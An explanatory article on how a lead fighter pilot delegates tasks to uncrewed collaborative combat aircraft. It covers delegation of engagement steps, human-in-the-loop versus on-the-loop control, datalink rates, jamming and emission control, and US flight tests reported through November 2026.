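# How a Fighter Pilot Delegates Tasks to Collaborative Combat Aircraft over Limited Datalinks

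## What are collaborative combat aircraft, and what does a lead pilot hand over to them?

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed combat jets that work with crewed aircraft and carry out assigned tasks under their own software. CCA is the US Air Force's term, and "loyal wingman" is an older, looser one. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes them in the usual way, as semi-autonomous jets that fly beside fighters such as the F-35, extend the fighters' sensors and weapons, and take on risk that would otherwise fall to a pilot. Manned-unmanned teaming is the broader term for crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together on one mission under the crewed side's command. The lead pilot flies the crewed aircraft and directs the uncrewed ones.

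The Air Force wants these aircraft mainly to enlarge its fleet. By 2022 the fleet was less than half the size it had been in 1990, according to an analysis cited in *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. New crewed fighters cost too much and arrive too slowly to fill the gap. A jet without a cockpit needs no life support, displays or ejection seat, and the Air Force aims to pay about a third of the price of an F-35 for each one. But someone who is already busy in a cockpit has to direct the extra aircraft.

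### An imagined patrol

Suppose a lead pilot in an F-22 has three CCAs, each with two air-to-air missiles. The pilot orders them to patrol a 60-by-40-kilometre area for forty minutes, stay east of a border, keep their radars off unless something approaches, and report what they find. The order travels over the datalink, the radio connection that carries orders, positions, sensor data and status between aircraft. Because the order is for a group, it is a team task. Software has to split it into vehicle tasks, which specify where each aircraft should go, what it should do, for how long and within what limits.

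Ten minutes in, one CCA picks up two contacts on its infrared sensor. One is fast and heading straight for the patrol area. The other is slower and on a path an airliner might fly. Then the link begins to fade. The pilot's display, which had been refreshing every second, soon shows a picture thirty seconds old. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres in that time. A little later the display stops refreshing altogether. The CCAs are now in lost link, the state in which an uncrewed aircraft can no longer exchange messages with its controller.

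Many decisions have come up by now. Which CCA should leave its part of the area to take a closer look? Should it switch on its radar to get a better track, even though that would reveal its position? (Emission control is the deliberate limiting of radio and radar transmissions.) Is the fast contact hostile, and what is the slow one? Should anyone shoot, at which contact, and from which aircraft? Once the link is lost, does an order from two minutes ago still apply?

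The pilot could take any of these decisions while the link works. Mission software aboard the CCAs could take most of them, at least technically, and so could another human controller. The U.S. Air Force briefing slides *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* divide control by role: maintenance crews launch the aircraft, command centres monitor them worldwide, and several different platforms can give tactical orders. People on the ground may also have taken some of the decisions before take-off, by writing limits into the mission plan.

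### An order in place of a control stick

When most people picture a military drone, they think of a remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper. A crew on the ground steers it and points its camera over a radio or satellite link. If the link breaks, the crew can no longer steer the aircraft, so the mission largely stops and the aircraft typically follows a route the crew loaded beforehand.

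A CCA receives an order and works out the flying for itself. U.S. Air Force slides list "direct aircraft control" for the remotely piloted aircraft and "intent-based commands and monitoring" for the CCA. CSIS had similarly defined the autonomy of these aircraft as the ability to follow orders and take part in complex missions without step-by-step instructions. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot sent high-level commands to a YFQ-44A, one of the two American CCA designs, and the software on board turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat in real time, Airforce Technology reported. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the combat tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pilot left to the software.

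The orders used in another demonstration are public, though only in the manufacturer's account. EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20 in joint* says an F-22 pilot could order an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA, to change waypoints, perform tactical manoeuvres, fly a combat air patrol or engage an airborne threat. These orders leave very different amounts of decision-making to the aircraft. Giving it a new waypoint is close to steering it. An order to fly a combat air patrol leaves it to manage turns, spacing and fuel. An order to engage a threat can leave the whole geometry of the attack to the aircraft. Whether the aircraft also chooses the threat depends on how the pilot words the order and what input the software accepts.

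Mission autonomy is the software that turns an order into tactical behaviour. It is separate from the flight software, which keeps the aircraft in the air. Certifying an aircraft as safe to fly takes so long that companies tend to freeze its software afterwards. CSIS explains that the Air Force's common standard for these aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, lets engineers change the mission software in bounded modules while leaving the certified flight software largely alone. The standard also allows the Air Force to buy the two from different companies. The same aircraft may therefore respond differently to "patrol this area" after a software update or a change of supplier, which also changes what the pilot hands over with that order.

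### The steps of an engagement

American doctrine divides an attack into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When discussing delegation, it helps to divide the middle of that sequence further and treat choosing a target, approving the attack and releasing the weapon as separate steps, because a different person or machine can perform each one.

| Step | In the imagined patrol | Kind of decision | Who could take it |
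|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A CCA searches its part of the area and picks up two contacts | Tactical: where to look, whether to use radar | Software, within the pilot's limits on emissions |
| Identify | Hostile fighter, friendly aircraft or airliner? | Tactical in form, but the lethal steps rest on it | Software proposes an answer; the pilot or another controller confirms it |
| Track | One CCA holds the contacts while another moves to get a second angle | Tactical and flying | Software |
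| Choose | The fast contact, the slow one, both or neither | Lethal | The pilot, or software within an area and class of target that a human has set |
| Approve | Permission to attack | Lethal | The pilot at that moment, or a human in advance |
| Release | The CCA moves into range and launches | Flying, once a human has approved; lethal if nobody has | Software carries out the sequence |
| Assess | Did the missile hit, and is a second one needed? | Tactical; a second shot is a new lethal decision | Software reports; the pilot decides on another attack |

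All seven steps involve flying decisions, such as holding altitude, avoiding the other CCAs and keeping enough fuel to get home. Each aircraft makes these itself, because otherwise the lead pilot would be remotely operating three jets at once. Designs can differ most in how they handle tactical decisions. In a cautious design, a CCA would need the pilot's approval before leaving its part of the area or turning on a radar, while in a bolder one it would act first and report afterwards.

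Delegating identification calls for more caution than its place in the table suggests, because labelling a contact can lead to an attack even though it doesn't fire a weapon. Suppose the software marks the slow contact as a hostile aircraft, and the pilot, who has a thirty-second-old picture and cannot see the sensor data, approves an attack on it. The pilot has then made the lethal decision based on the software's judgement.

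The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its announcement of a July 2026 missile firing, that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, may decide to release a weapon. The same announcement quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

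The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves an attack on a particular aircraft and the software then handles the manoeuvre and the launch. They are harder to reconcile if "parameters" can mean an area, a time window and a type of target, because then the software chooses the individual target. The announcement does not say which the general meant.

A target-level choice is a human decision about whether to attack one particular object, as distinct from a decision about a task, an area or a class of target. For example, "Attack the fast contact" is a target-level choice, but "Attack any hostile fighter that enters the patrol area in the next ten minutes" is not, even though a human also gives that order and answers for it. If the software picks a target and the pilot only presses a button to consent, the pilot has formally made a target-level choice, but how meaningful that choice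 is depends on how long the pilot had and what the display showed.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop attacks nothing until a human approves, whereas one with a human on the loop proceeds unless a human stops it. While the datalink works well, the two can look similar from the cockpit, because in both the pilot reads a message and answers yes or no.

The two arrangements lead to different outcomes when the link fades, because they treat a missing reply in opposite ways. With the pilot in the loop, the CCA requests permission to fire on the fast contact and holds fire if no answer arrives. The formation may then lose a CCA, or the F-22 itself, if the contact shoots first. With the pilot on the loop, the CCA announces that it will fire in, say, ten seconds, and does so unless it receives a veto. But the pilot may never have seen the announcement, or may have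 sent a veto that got lost on the way. Engineers can prevent such unsupervised attacks by allowing the on-the-loop mode only while the link demonstrably works. A lost link then stops the attack in both arrangements, so being on the loop offers no military advantage when the pilot is hardest to reach.

Prior authorisation is a way around this. A human authorises an attack in advance, with limits on target, place and time, and the CCA can act on that permission after the link is lost. In the patrol, the pilot might have authorised attacks on hostile fighters inside the area until the forty minutes were up. It is debatable whether that human is still in the loop, because the approval came before anyone had seen the contacts. If the slow contact is an airliner and the software misidentifies it as a hostile fighter, no human will check the identification before the CCA fires. Whether US policy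 permits this depends on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The Air Force's assurance that a human keeps command "at all times" is therefore easy to meet over a good link, but holds only in a restricted sense over a bad one. Either the weapons stay locked, or "command" has to include limits that a human set earlier.

### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The Air Force ordered two designs into production on 17 June 2026: General Atomics' FQ-42A, since named Vengeance, and Anduril's FQ-44A, named Fury. (The prototypes carry a Y in front, as in YFQ-44A.) The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink added an interim goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance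 and Fury* (2026). MeriTalk's headline, *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*, gives a larger number because it includes 500 aircraft of another type, a cheap successor to the Reaper.

The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027, its first request for money to buy the aircraft and not just develop them. When MeriTalk reported on the goal, Congress had not yet approved the sum and was funding the government through 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels.

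The mission autonomy software is further behind than the airframes. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are already under contract for a first six-month round. The Air Force intends to name a primary supplier by summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. It has therefore ordered the jets about a year before choosing the software that will interpret a pilot's commands. Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman* that a second generation of aircraft is in its concept phase, which could end by May 2027 with up to six designs going forward.

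In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 in flight, a first for the CCA effort according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The flight with the YFQ-44A followed a year later. The Air Force also means to pair CCAs with the F-35 and the future F-47. Both CCA designs have now fired a missile, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reports that both are due to operate alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft in December, at an exercise called Emerald Flag.

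Other countries are working on similar aircraft. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, from Boeing's Australian arm, first flew in 2021. It helped validate many of the ideas behind the American programme, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force taps Anduril, General Atomics for loyal wingman fleet* (2026). General Atomics plans to build variants of its design in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026), and Turkey is developing its own jet, the Kızılelma. China showed four new stealthy uncrewed designs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. It has also flown a two-seat version of its J-20 fighter, whose second crew member could manage uncrewed aircraft while the pilot flies. How much China's uncrewed aircraft can do without instructions is not publicly known.

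## What can the datalink carry, and how does it fail?

In the imagined patrol, the pilot's picture went from one second old to thirty seconds old before it froze. Radio links often fail gradually like this, and a pilot may still be able to send orders well after losing the ability to judge a target.

A tactical datalink is limited by its data rate, which is the number of bits it moves each second, and by delay, which is the time a message takes to arrive. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a turn to transmit or for a relay, since the signal itself covers 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond. The aircraft also need line of sight. By the usual rule of thumb, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal between two jets at 10,000 metres once they are about 800 kilometres apart, and between two at 100 metres once they are about 80 kilometres apart. Hills can block it sooner, and so can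 an aircraft's own fuselage in a steep turn. Even on a clear path, the signal weakens with range. Another aircraft can relay messages, but relaying uses up capacity, and so does every extra user. Any transmission may also reveal the aircraft's position to an enemy.

### Link 16 and the stealth fighters' links

Link 16 is NATO's main standard for exchanging tactical data between aircraft, ships and ground units. Its users take turns transmitting in time slots. According to Northrop Grumman's public guide *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, each second contains 128 slots, which network planners share out before the mission. In each slot a terminal either transmits or receives. A slot carries 3, 6 or 12 "words" of 70 data bits each, depending on how tightly the terminal packs them. The maximum is therefore 1,536 words a second, the figure Sorroche (2005) gives in *Tactical Digital Information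 Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)*. That is about 115 kilobits a second, counting the few extra bits in each word that help catch errors, while an ordinary home broadband connection is hundreds of times faster.

All the users of a net share those 115 kilobits. Planners most often give a participant a slot every 3, 6 or 12 seconds for a given kind of message. A CCA with one slot every 3 seconds could send 840 bits each time, or 280 bits a second on average. That is plenty for position and fuel, but a one-megabyte image would take almost eight hours. Planners can assign more slots and run several nets in parallel. In theory 127 nets fit, but they start to degrade one another when 20 to 30 operate in the same area. A terminal can also use only one net in any given slot.

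Delay on such a link therefore comes mainly from waiting for a time slot. An order that fits in one slot takes under eight milliseconds to send, but it may wait three seconds for that slot. Position reports normally go out every 12 seconds, according to Sorroche, and in that time a jet at 250 metres a second flies three kilometres.

Link 16 lacks the capacity for rich sensor data, but it is hard to disrupt and gives its users a common set of messages. Its terminals hop between 51 frequencies, changing every 13 microseconds in a pattern that only holders of the right key can follow. Radio waves travel about four kilometres in that time, so a distant jammer that listens for the signal and transmits on the same frequency is always too late. The network has no central station and keeps running when any one participant drops out. The standard messages already cover mission assignments, target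 data, fuel and weapons status, images, and the transfer of control over a remotely piloted aircraft, so much of the vocabulary for directing a CCA exists.

Link 16 terminals generally broadcast in all directions, which suits a large force but not an aircraft trying to stay hidden. Stealth fighters use narrow beams instead. SLDinfo's *Crafting 21st Century Integrated Air-Enabled Combat Capability*, an interview with Northrop Grumman staff, traces the F-35's Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) to an earlier link that let F-22s talk to each other with little risk of detection. MADL works at 12 to 18 gigahertz, more than ten times the frequency of Link 16, and points its beam at the receiving aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator*. An enemy outside the beam receives much less of the signal. Edwards Air Force Base's *Multiple F-35s take to the skies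 to test communication data links* describes MADL as a high-data-rate link for sharing air and ground threats within a flight, but doesn't give the rate.

A narrow beam only works if each aircraft knows roughly where its partner is and has an antenna facing that way. It also keeps out anyone without the matching equipment. The F-22, for example, is due to be the first fighter to direct CCAs, but its older radios and very strict emission limits have made it hard to connect even to other crewed aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.

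### What is public about CCA radios

Very little is public about the radios in the production CCAs. The fullest description, in General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025), covers the October 2025 flight in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 from a tablet. Both aircraft carried L3Harris software-defined radios, whose signal format engineers can change by loading new software, and communicated over the firm's BANSHEE datalinks. Two years earlier, General Atomics had tested an MQ-20 with Waveform X, a signal format that the US government owns, as L3Harris (2024) reported. Government ownership could let the Air Force put the same format into radios from competing companies, much as it hopes to do with the mission software.

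Later accounts give less detail about the radio. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* mentions only "a tactical data link" for a February 2026 flight of an F-22 and an MQ-20. Neither Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) nor Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* names the radio used in the October 2026 flight with the YFQ-44A.

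L3Harris' data sheet for one BANSHEE model, *BANSHEE Advanced Tactical Data Link (ATDL) Transceiver* (2025), lists data rates from 4 kilobits to 11 megabits a second, up to 32 users, and a delay of less than 64 milliseconds across the whole group. The radio transmits at one watt. Each radio connects directly to six neighbours, so in a large group messages have to pass through other aircraft.

These figures aren't a specification for CCA radios. L3Harris markets this model for swarming weapons and expendable aircraft, and lists a maximum relative speed of 250 knots, about 130 metres a second. Two jets flying in opposite directions at 250 metres a second each would have a relative speed almost four times that limit. The sheet also doesn't give the maximum distance or level of jamming at which the radio still reaches 11 megabits a second. But the figures do show how widely one radio's data rate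 can vary, since its fastest rate is 2,750 times its slowest.

### Why an order gets through when the evidence does not

At 50 kilobits a second, close to what a whole Link 16 net carries at its middle packing density, a 500-bit order takes

500 ÷ 50,000 = 0.01 seconds.

Five hundred bits sounds tiny, but the longest standard Link 16 message has only 560 data bits. Both ends already know the format, so the sender transmits a few coded numbers, such as the corners of an area, a start time and a type of task, and no sentences. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, and over the same link it takes

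8,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 160 seconds.

The pilot can therefore send an order to attack the slow contact in a hundredth of a second, but must wait well over two minutes for an image that might show the contact is an airliner. At BANSHEE's top listed rate, the image would take less than a second. At the bottom rate, it would take more than half an hour, while the order would take an eighth of a second. A demonstration in which commands arrive promptly is weak evidence that the pilot could also have checked a target over the same link.

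Engineers can compress an image or send only part of it. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, estimated that sending a large radar image every 30 seconds would need about 10 megabits a second. Commercial compression could reduce the data by a factor of eight, but Ghashghai left it out of the calculations to keep the quality that precise identification requires. Ghashghai also suggested having software pick out a few small areas of interest and sending only those. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits a pixel, takes 1.6 seconds to send at 50 kilobits a second. But the software then chooses what the pilot sees, and the pilot can't notice something important just outside the patch.

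Compressing the one-megabyte image eightfold would cut the wait from 160 seconds to 20. Meanwhile the target keeps moving. At 300 metres a second it covers

300 × 20 = 6,000 metres,

so it may be six kilometres from where the CCA reported it. If the pilot doesn't know its direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres. During the full 160 seconds it would fly 48 kilometres, most of the length of the patrol area.

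A display can reduce this error by assuming that the target has held its course and speed. That assumption is probably right for an airliner and probably wrong for a fighter that has noticed the CCA. An order can also refer to a track, the numbered record that the aircraft keep for each contact, instead of a place on the map. If the CCA still has the right contact on its own sensors, it can then act on current data even though the pilot's picture is old. But two aircraft sometimes give the same contact different numbers. Link 16 has a message type for resolving these duplicates, and a slow link delays that message too.

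### Why jamming is worse when the aircraft spread out

A jammer transmits noise on the link's frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the message. Whether this works depends on how strong the friendly signal is compared with the noise at the receiver.

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the received power falls with the square of the distance. Engineers measure this in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Ghashghai uses the standard formula for the loss in open air:

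loss = 92.4 + 20 log₁₀(frequency in gigahertz) + 20 log₁₀(distance in kilometres)

Doubling the distance adds 20 log₁₀(2), or about 6 decibels, which means that a quarter of the power arrives.

Sending CCAs ahead to take risks in the pilot's place makes it easier for an enemy to cut them off from the pilot. Suppose an F-22 sends orders to a CCA 10 kilometres ahead while an enemy jams from 200 kilometres beyond the CCA. With equal antennas and no special protection, the jammer needs (200 ÷ 10)² = 400 times the F-22's transmitting power for its noise to match the signal at the CCA. If the CCA is 40 kilometres from the F-22 and the jammer is still 200 kilometres from the CCA, the jammer needs only 25 times the power. If the CCA flies those extra 30 kilometres towards the jammer, the jammer is only 170 kilometres from it and needs about 18 times the power.

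Slowing the link down is one defence against jamming, because sending fewer bits a second lets the transmitter put more energy into each bit. The Common Data Link, which American reconnaissance aircraft use to send images, drops from about 270 to 10 megabits a second when jammed. Ghashghai put the gain at about 14 decibels, enough to make up for a fivefold increase in distance. Frequency hopping also reduces speed: making a link ten times as resistant to jamming cuts its data throughput to roughly a tenth, according to *NCW 101 3* (2010), an introduction to military networking. A link that slows down to resist jamming may therefore be too slow to send images.

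Some antennas can reduce jamming without this sacrifice by turning a blind spot towards the jammer. Ghashghai estimates that this can cancel 20 to 60 decibels of the jammer's noise, though the benefit depends on how many jammers there are and how the aircraft moves. Ghashghai assumed that the jammers were on the ground and that friendly forces controlled the air. A CCA in a contested air battle could also face airborne jammers, which may get much closer.

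### The price of transmitting

Jamming acts on the receiver, but an enemy can also listen for radio signals to find the transmitter, and gives no sign of doing so. Ghashghai calculated that for a simple detector to notice a ten-millisecond transmission, the received signal must be about 15 decibels stronger than for a ten-second one. In open air, the listener must therefore be five or six times closer.

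The 500-bit order also takes ten milliseconds to send at 50 kilobits a second, while the image keeps the transmitter on for 160 seconds. Like a low data rate, emission control therefore leaves room for brief orders but not for the evidence behind them. Sending the order exposes the F-22 for an instant, while sending the image exposes the CCA for minutes. A commander might accept that because the CCA is cheaper and has no one aboard, but the CCA becomes easier to find and shoot down just when its sensors are most useful.

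CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* argues that CCA control should centre on the mission leader when a task needs quick adjustments, and that the pilot then needs "high-bandwidth, low-latency comms". The F-22's emission limits make such a link hardest to use near an enemy who is listening, which complicates the case for putting the pilot in charge of every detail. A narrow beam is harder to detect, but the enemy may still be in line with it or pick up the energy that antennas leak to the sides.

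### Five ways for a link to degrade

A degraded link can be slow, intermittent, one-way, or deliberately kept silent, or it can split the aircraft into groups that cannot communicate with each other. The table has two rows for the one-way case because losing orders and losing reports have very different consequences.

| State of the link | What the lead pilot loses | What the CCA loses |
|---|---|---|
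| Slow | Images and up-to-date positions | Quick answers, and sensor data from other aircraft |
| Intermittent | A continuous picture, and certainty that the last order arrived | A way to tell a refusal from a lost reply |
| One-way: only orders arrive | Every report, including confirmation of orders | The means to ask permission, give a warning or point out a mistake |
| One-way: only reports arrive | The power to redirect or stop the CCA | New orders, vetoes and cancellations |
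| Split into groups | Contact with some of the CCAs | Contact with the pilot, with some other CCAs, or with both |
| Silent by choice | Routine reports, and the freedom to send orders without risk | The freedom to report or ask without risk |

An intermittent link's average data rate doesn't show how long its outages last. A link that runs at 100 kilobits a second half the time carries as many bits as a steady one at 50. But if it drops out for 20 seconds at a stretch, the pilot has the six-kilometre problem again, and a long image transfer may have to start over unless the radio can resume it.

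A jammer affects each receiver separately, so it can easily leave a link working in only one direction. If the jammer is 20 kilometres from the CCA and 60 from the F-22, its noise is nine times as strong at the CCA. The F-22's orders may then fail to arrive while the CCA's reports still reach the pilot. This is the worst combination for a human on the loop, because the pilot can watch an attack unfold but cannot stop it. If only the orders get through, the pilot may not know they arrived. A Link 16 mission assignment calls for an acknowledgement, but if none comes, the pilot cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost.

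The network can split when the aircraft relaying messages turns away, loses line of sight or gets shot down. Each group may still have a working network of its own. Link 16 terminals normally synchronize their clocks to one designated participant, but according to *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, they can run for hours without it once their clocks have warmed up. The two groups can therefore keep operating with different pictures of the same battle, and both may send an aircraft after the same contact.

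Unlike in the other states, the radios still work when aircraft are silent by choice. A CCA can stop transmitting and keep listening, and Link 16 allows a terminal to stay synchronised with the network without sending anything. A pilot who is willing to transmit can therefore still send orders to silent CCAs. If the pilot is silent too, the formation has to rely on signals and plans agreed beforehand. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) describes how crewed formations already do this by rocking their wings and following timed, pre-briefed plans. A CCA would need a camera and software that recognise a rocking wing, and would have to be close enough to see it. Either side can break silence in an emergency, at the risk of being found.

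The CCA cannot distinguish several of these states. If no messages arrive, the pilot may be keeping silent, a jammer may be drowning out the signal, a hill may be blocking it, or the F-22 may be gone. Engineers therefore have to choose how long the software waits before treating the link as lost. At its simpler settings, the simulation standard that Sorroche describes drops a participant after 60 seconds without a position report. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in that time. A much shorter limit would make the CCA treat ordinary gaps as a lost link, while a longer one would leave it following orders that the pilot may already have tried to cancel.

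## What have flight tests shown so far?

By the end of November 2026, F-22 pilots had given orders to individual uncrewed jets in flight, and both American CCA designs had each fired a missile. Public accounts of these flights don't mention a jammed or fading datalink, or a fighter pilot directing more than one uncrewed aircraft at a time.

Much of the detail comes from companies with aircraft or software to sell, so the table of American flights gives the source of each account. The Air Force may have tried things marked "not reported" without releasing the results.

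| Flight (source of the account) | Uncrewed aircraft | Who gave the orders, and from where | What they delegated | Who authorised a weapon | Degraded link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 and MQ-20, October 2025 (companies) | One | F-22 pilot, in the cockpit | A "specific mission profile" | No weapon reported | Not reported |
| F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026 (company) | One | F-22 pilot, in the cockpit | Waypoints, manoeuvres, a patrol, simulated attacks | Simulated attacks only; approval not reported | Not reported |
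| YFQ-42A, four hours, February 2026 (Air Force and company) | One | One operator, on the ground | Flying the mission from the operator's commands | No weapon reported | Not reported |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 (Air Force and company) | One | An operator, reportedly on the ground | The approach and the launch sequence | The operator | Not reported |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 (Air Force) | One | F-22 pilot, in the cockpit | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | Simulated combat only; approval not reported | Not reported |
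| CCA formation, 26 October 2026 (company) | Several; number not reported | Not reported | Formation flying and joint tactics against distant aircraft | No weapon reported | Not reported |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 (Air Force and company) | One | An operator; location not reported | The launch sequence | A human operator, under Air Force policy | Not reported |

### An F-22 pilot with one MQ-20

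The flight of 21 October 2025 mainly tested a connection. The pilot's orders went from the tablet through a module on the F-22 called GRACE, then from one software-defined radio to another on the MQ-20, according to StratPost's *F-22 Commands Drone During LMT, GA-ASI MUM-T Tests*. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, described the task only as "a specific mission profile" in AviationPros' *Lockheed Martin Controls UAS Drone From Cockpit of Airborne F-22 Raptor* (2025). This description could mean a route that engineers loaded before take-off and the pilot only started, or a task that left real decisions to the MQ-20's software.

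General Atomics paid for the demonstration from its own research budget to show "the art of the possible", according to EurAsian Times' *World’s Deadliest, F-22 Raptor, Gets Deadlier!*. So it was closer to a showcase than a trial against Air Force requirements. The Air Force was already planning to buy kits that would let its F-22s control CCAs.

In February 2026, General Atomics announced another flight with an F-22 and an MQ-20, this time at Edwards Air Force Base in California and with government autonomy software. The pilot's orders now included a patrol and simulated attacks on airborne threats. The MQ-20 used its own sensors and sent messages back, so orders and reports passed continuously between the two aircraft, Air Force Times reported. David Alexander, president of General Atomics, praised the software's ability to use those sensors "to make independent decisions", but he gave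 no examples, so the phrase could mean turning to avoid a collision or choosing between two targets.

It isn't clear which software ran on which aircraft. Air Force Times reports that the government's autonomy software was on the F-22 and the pilot's control interface was on the MQ-20, an odd place for a pilot's interface. EDR Magazine reports that the F-22 sent commands through that interface, which makes more sense. The location of the autonomy software matters when the link weakens, because software on the F-22 would have to send the MQ-20 a steady stream of messages to direct each manoeuvre, while software on the MQ-20 could keep working from a single order.

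### Different companies' software on one aircraft

The YFQ-42A's four-hour flight used a CCA prototype instead of a stand-in. Oxford (2026), in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*, reports that Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software generated the piloting commands while one person on the ground controlled the mission. Oxford also says the event paired the jet with crewed fighters, which Air Force Times does not mention. In both accounts, control stayed on the ground.

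Four hours is six times as long as the imagined patrol, which is encouraging for the software's reliability. But the flight is weak evidence about what a lead pilot could manage, because an operator at a ground station is not flying an aircraft or under fire.

The Air Force counted the flight as part of its validation of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the common standard that separates mission autonomy from flight software and specifies the data they exchange. In simplified terms, the mission autonomy sends commands to fly at a given heading, altitude and speed, or to point a sensor in a certain direction. The flight software moves the control surfaces, and the aircraft returns its position, fuel state and sensor tracks.

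Anduril tested the standard in February 2026 by flying a YFQ-44A carrying two rival programs, its own Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the aircraft switched programs after the first completed its tests, then landed. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that an MQ-20 has also switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program. The US Navy is adopting its own version of the standard. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, said it had made major progress on the interfaces during a mission in which an autonomous aircraft flew out of its operator's sight.

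Anduril's engineers worked with Shield AI's team for several months to integrate Hivemind, according to Anduril's statement in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026). Once a program is integrated, updates could be quick. Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, as UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports.

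Switching programs in mid-air shows that both can fly the aircraft, but not that they respond to an order in the same way. A lead pilot has to predict what a CCA will do when the display goes blank, and a pilot who is used to one program may wrongly predict what the other will do.

### The July missile shot

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for attacking aircraft beyond visual range, at a "digital target" that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force photograph *Test phase* (2026) dates the flight to 10 July. Before the shot, the jet carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. The engineers then tested the data connection between the aircraft and the weapon, using operator commands in a simulated environment.

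In Anduril's brief account of the shot, its Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired "as instructed" (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). The operator therefore chose the target and authorised the attack, apparently in a single order, and the software then carried out the launch.

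Neither the software nor the human had to do much to find and identify the target in this test. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* says the aircraft sought out the target and locked on, but Anduril claimed only that the software received a track. Because the target was simulated, nobody had to work out whether it was a fighter or an airliner. No account mentions a second contact that the operator had to rule out, so approving this attack was probably much easier than approving one in a crowded sky.

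New Atlas also says the person who gave the order to fire was on the ground. The U.S. Air Force and Anduril refer only to an operator, and neither mentions a crewed fighter. General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" therefore describes how the Air Force plans to use the aircraft better than it describes this flight.

Anduril called the shot "beyond-line-of-sight", but its statement doesn't make clear whether the target was too far away for the jet to see directly or the operator's order reached the jet without a direct radio path. In the second case, a relay or satellite must have carried the order, and the test would be evidence about long-distance control as well as weapons.

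News reports disagree on whether the missile was live. New Atlas called it live, and Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) described a "live munition", but an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the AIM-120 was inert. That is the most specific official answer, and it is compatible with the U.S. Air Force release, which calls the event a live-fire test but doesn't state what the missile contained. An inert missile typically has no explosive warhead but can still have a working motor and guidance, so firing one is a live-fire test in the sense that a missile actually launches from the aircraft.

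General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that "it was tracking the target". If he meant the missile, this could be true even without a physical target. An AIM-120 usually flies the first part of its course on position updates from another aircraft, then turns on its own radar near the end. The updates could have described a digital target, but the missile's radar would not have detected it.

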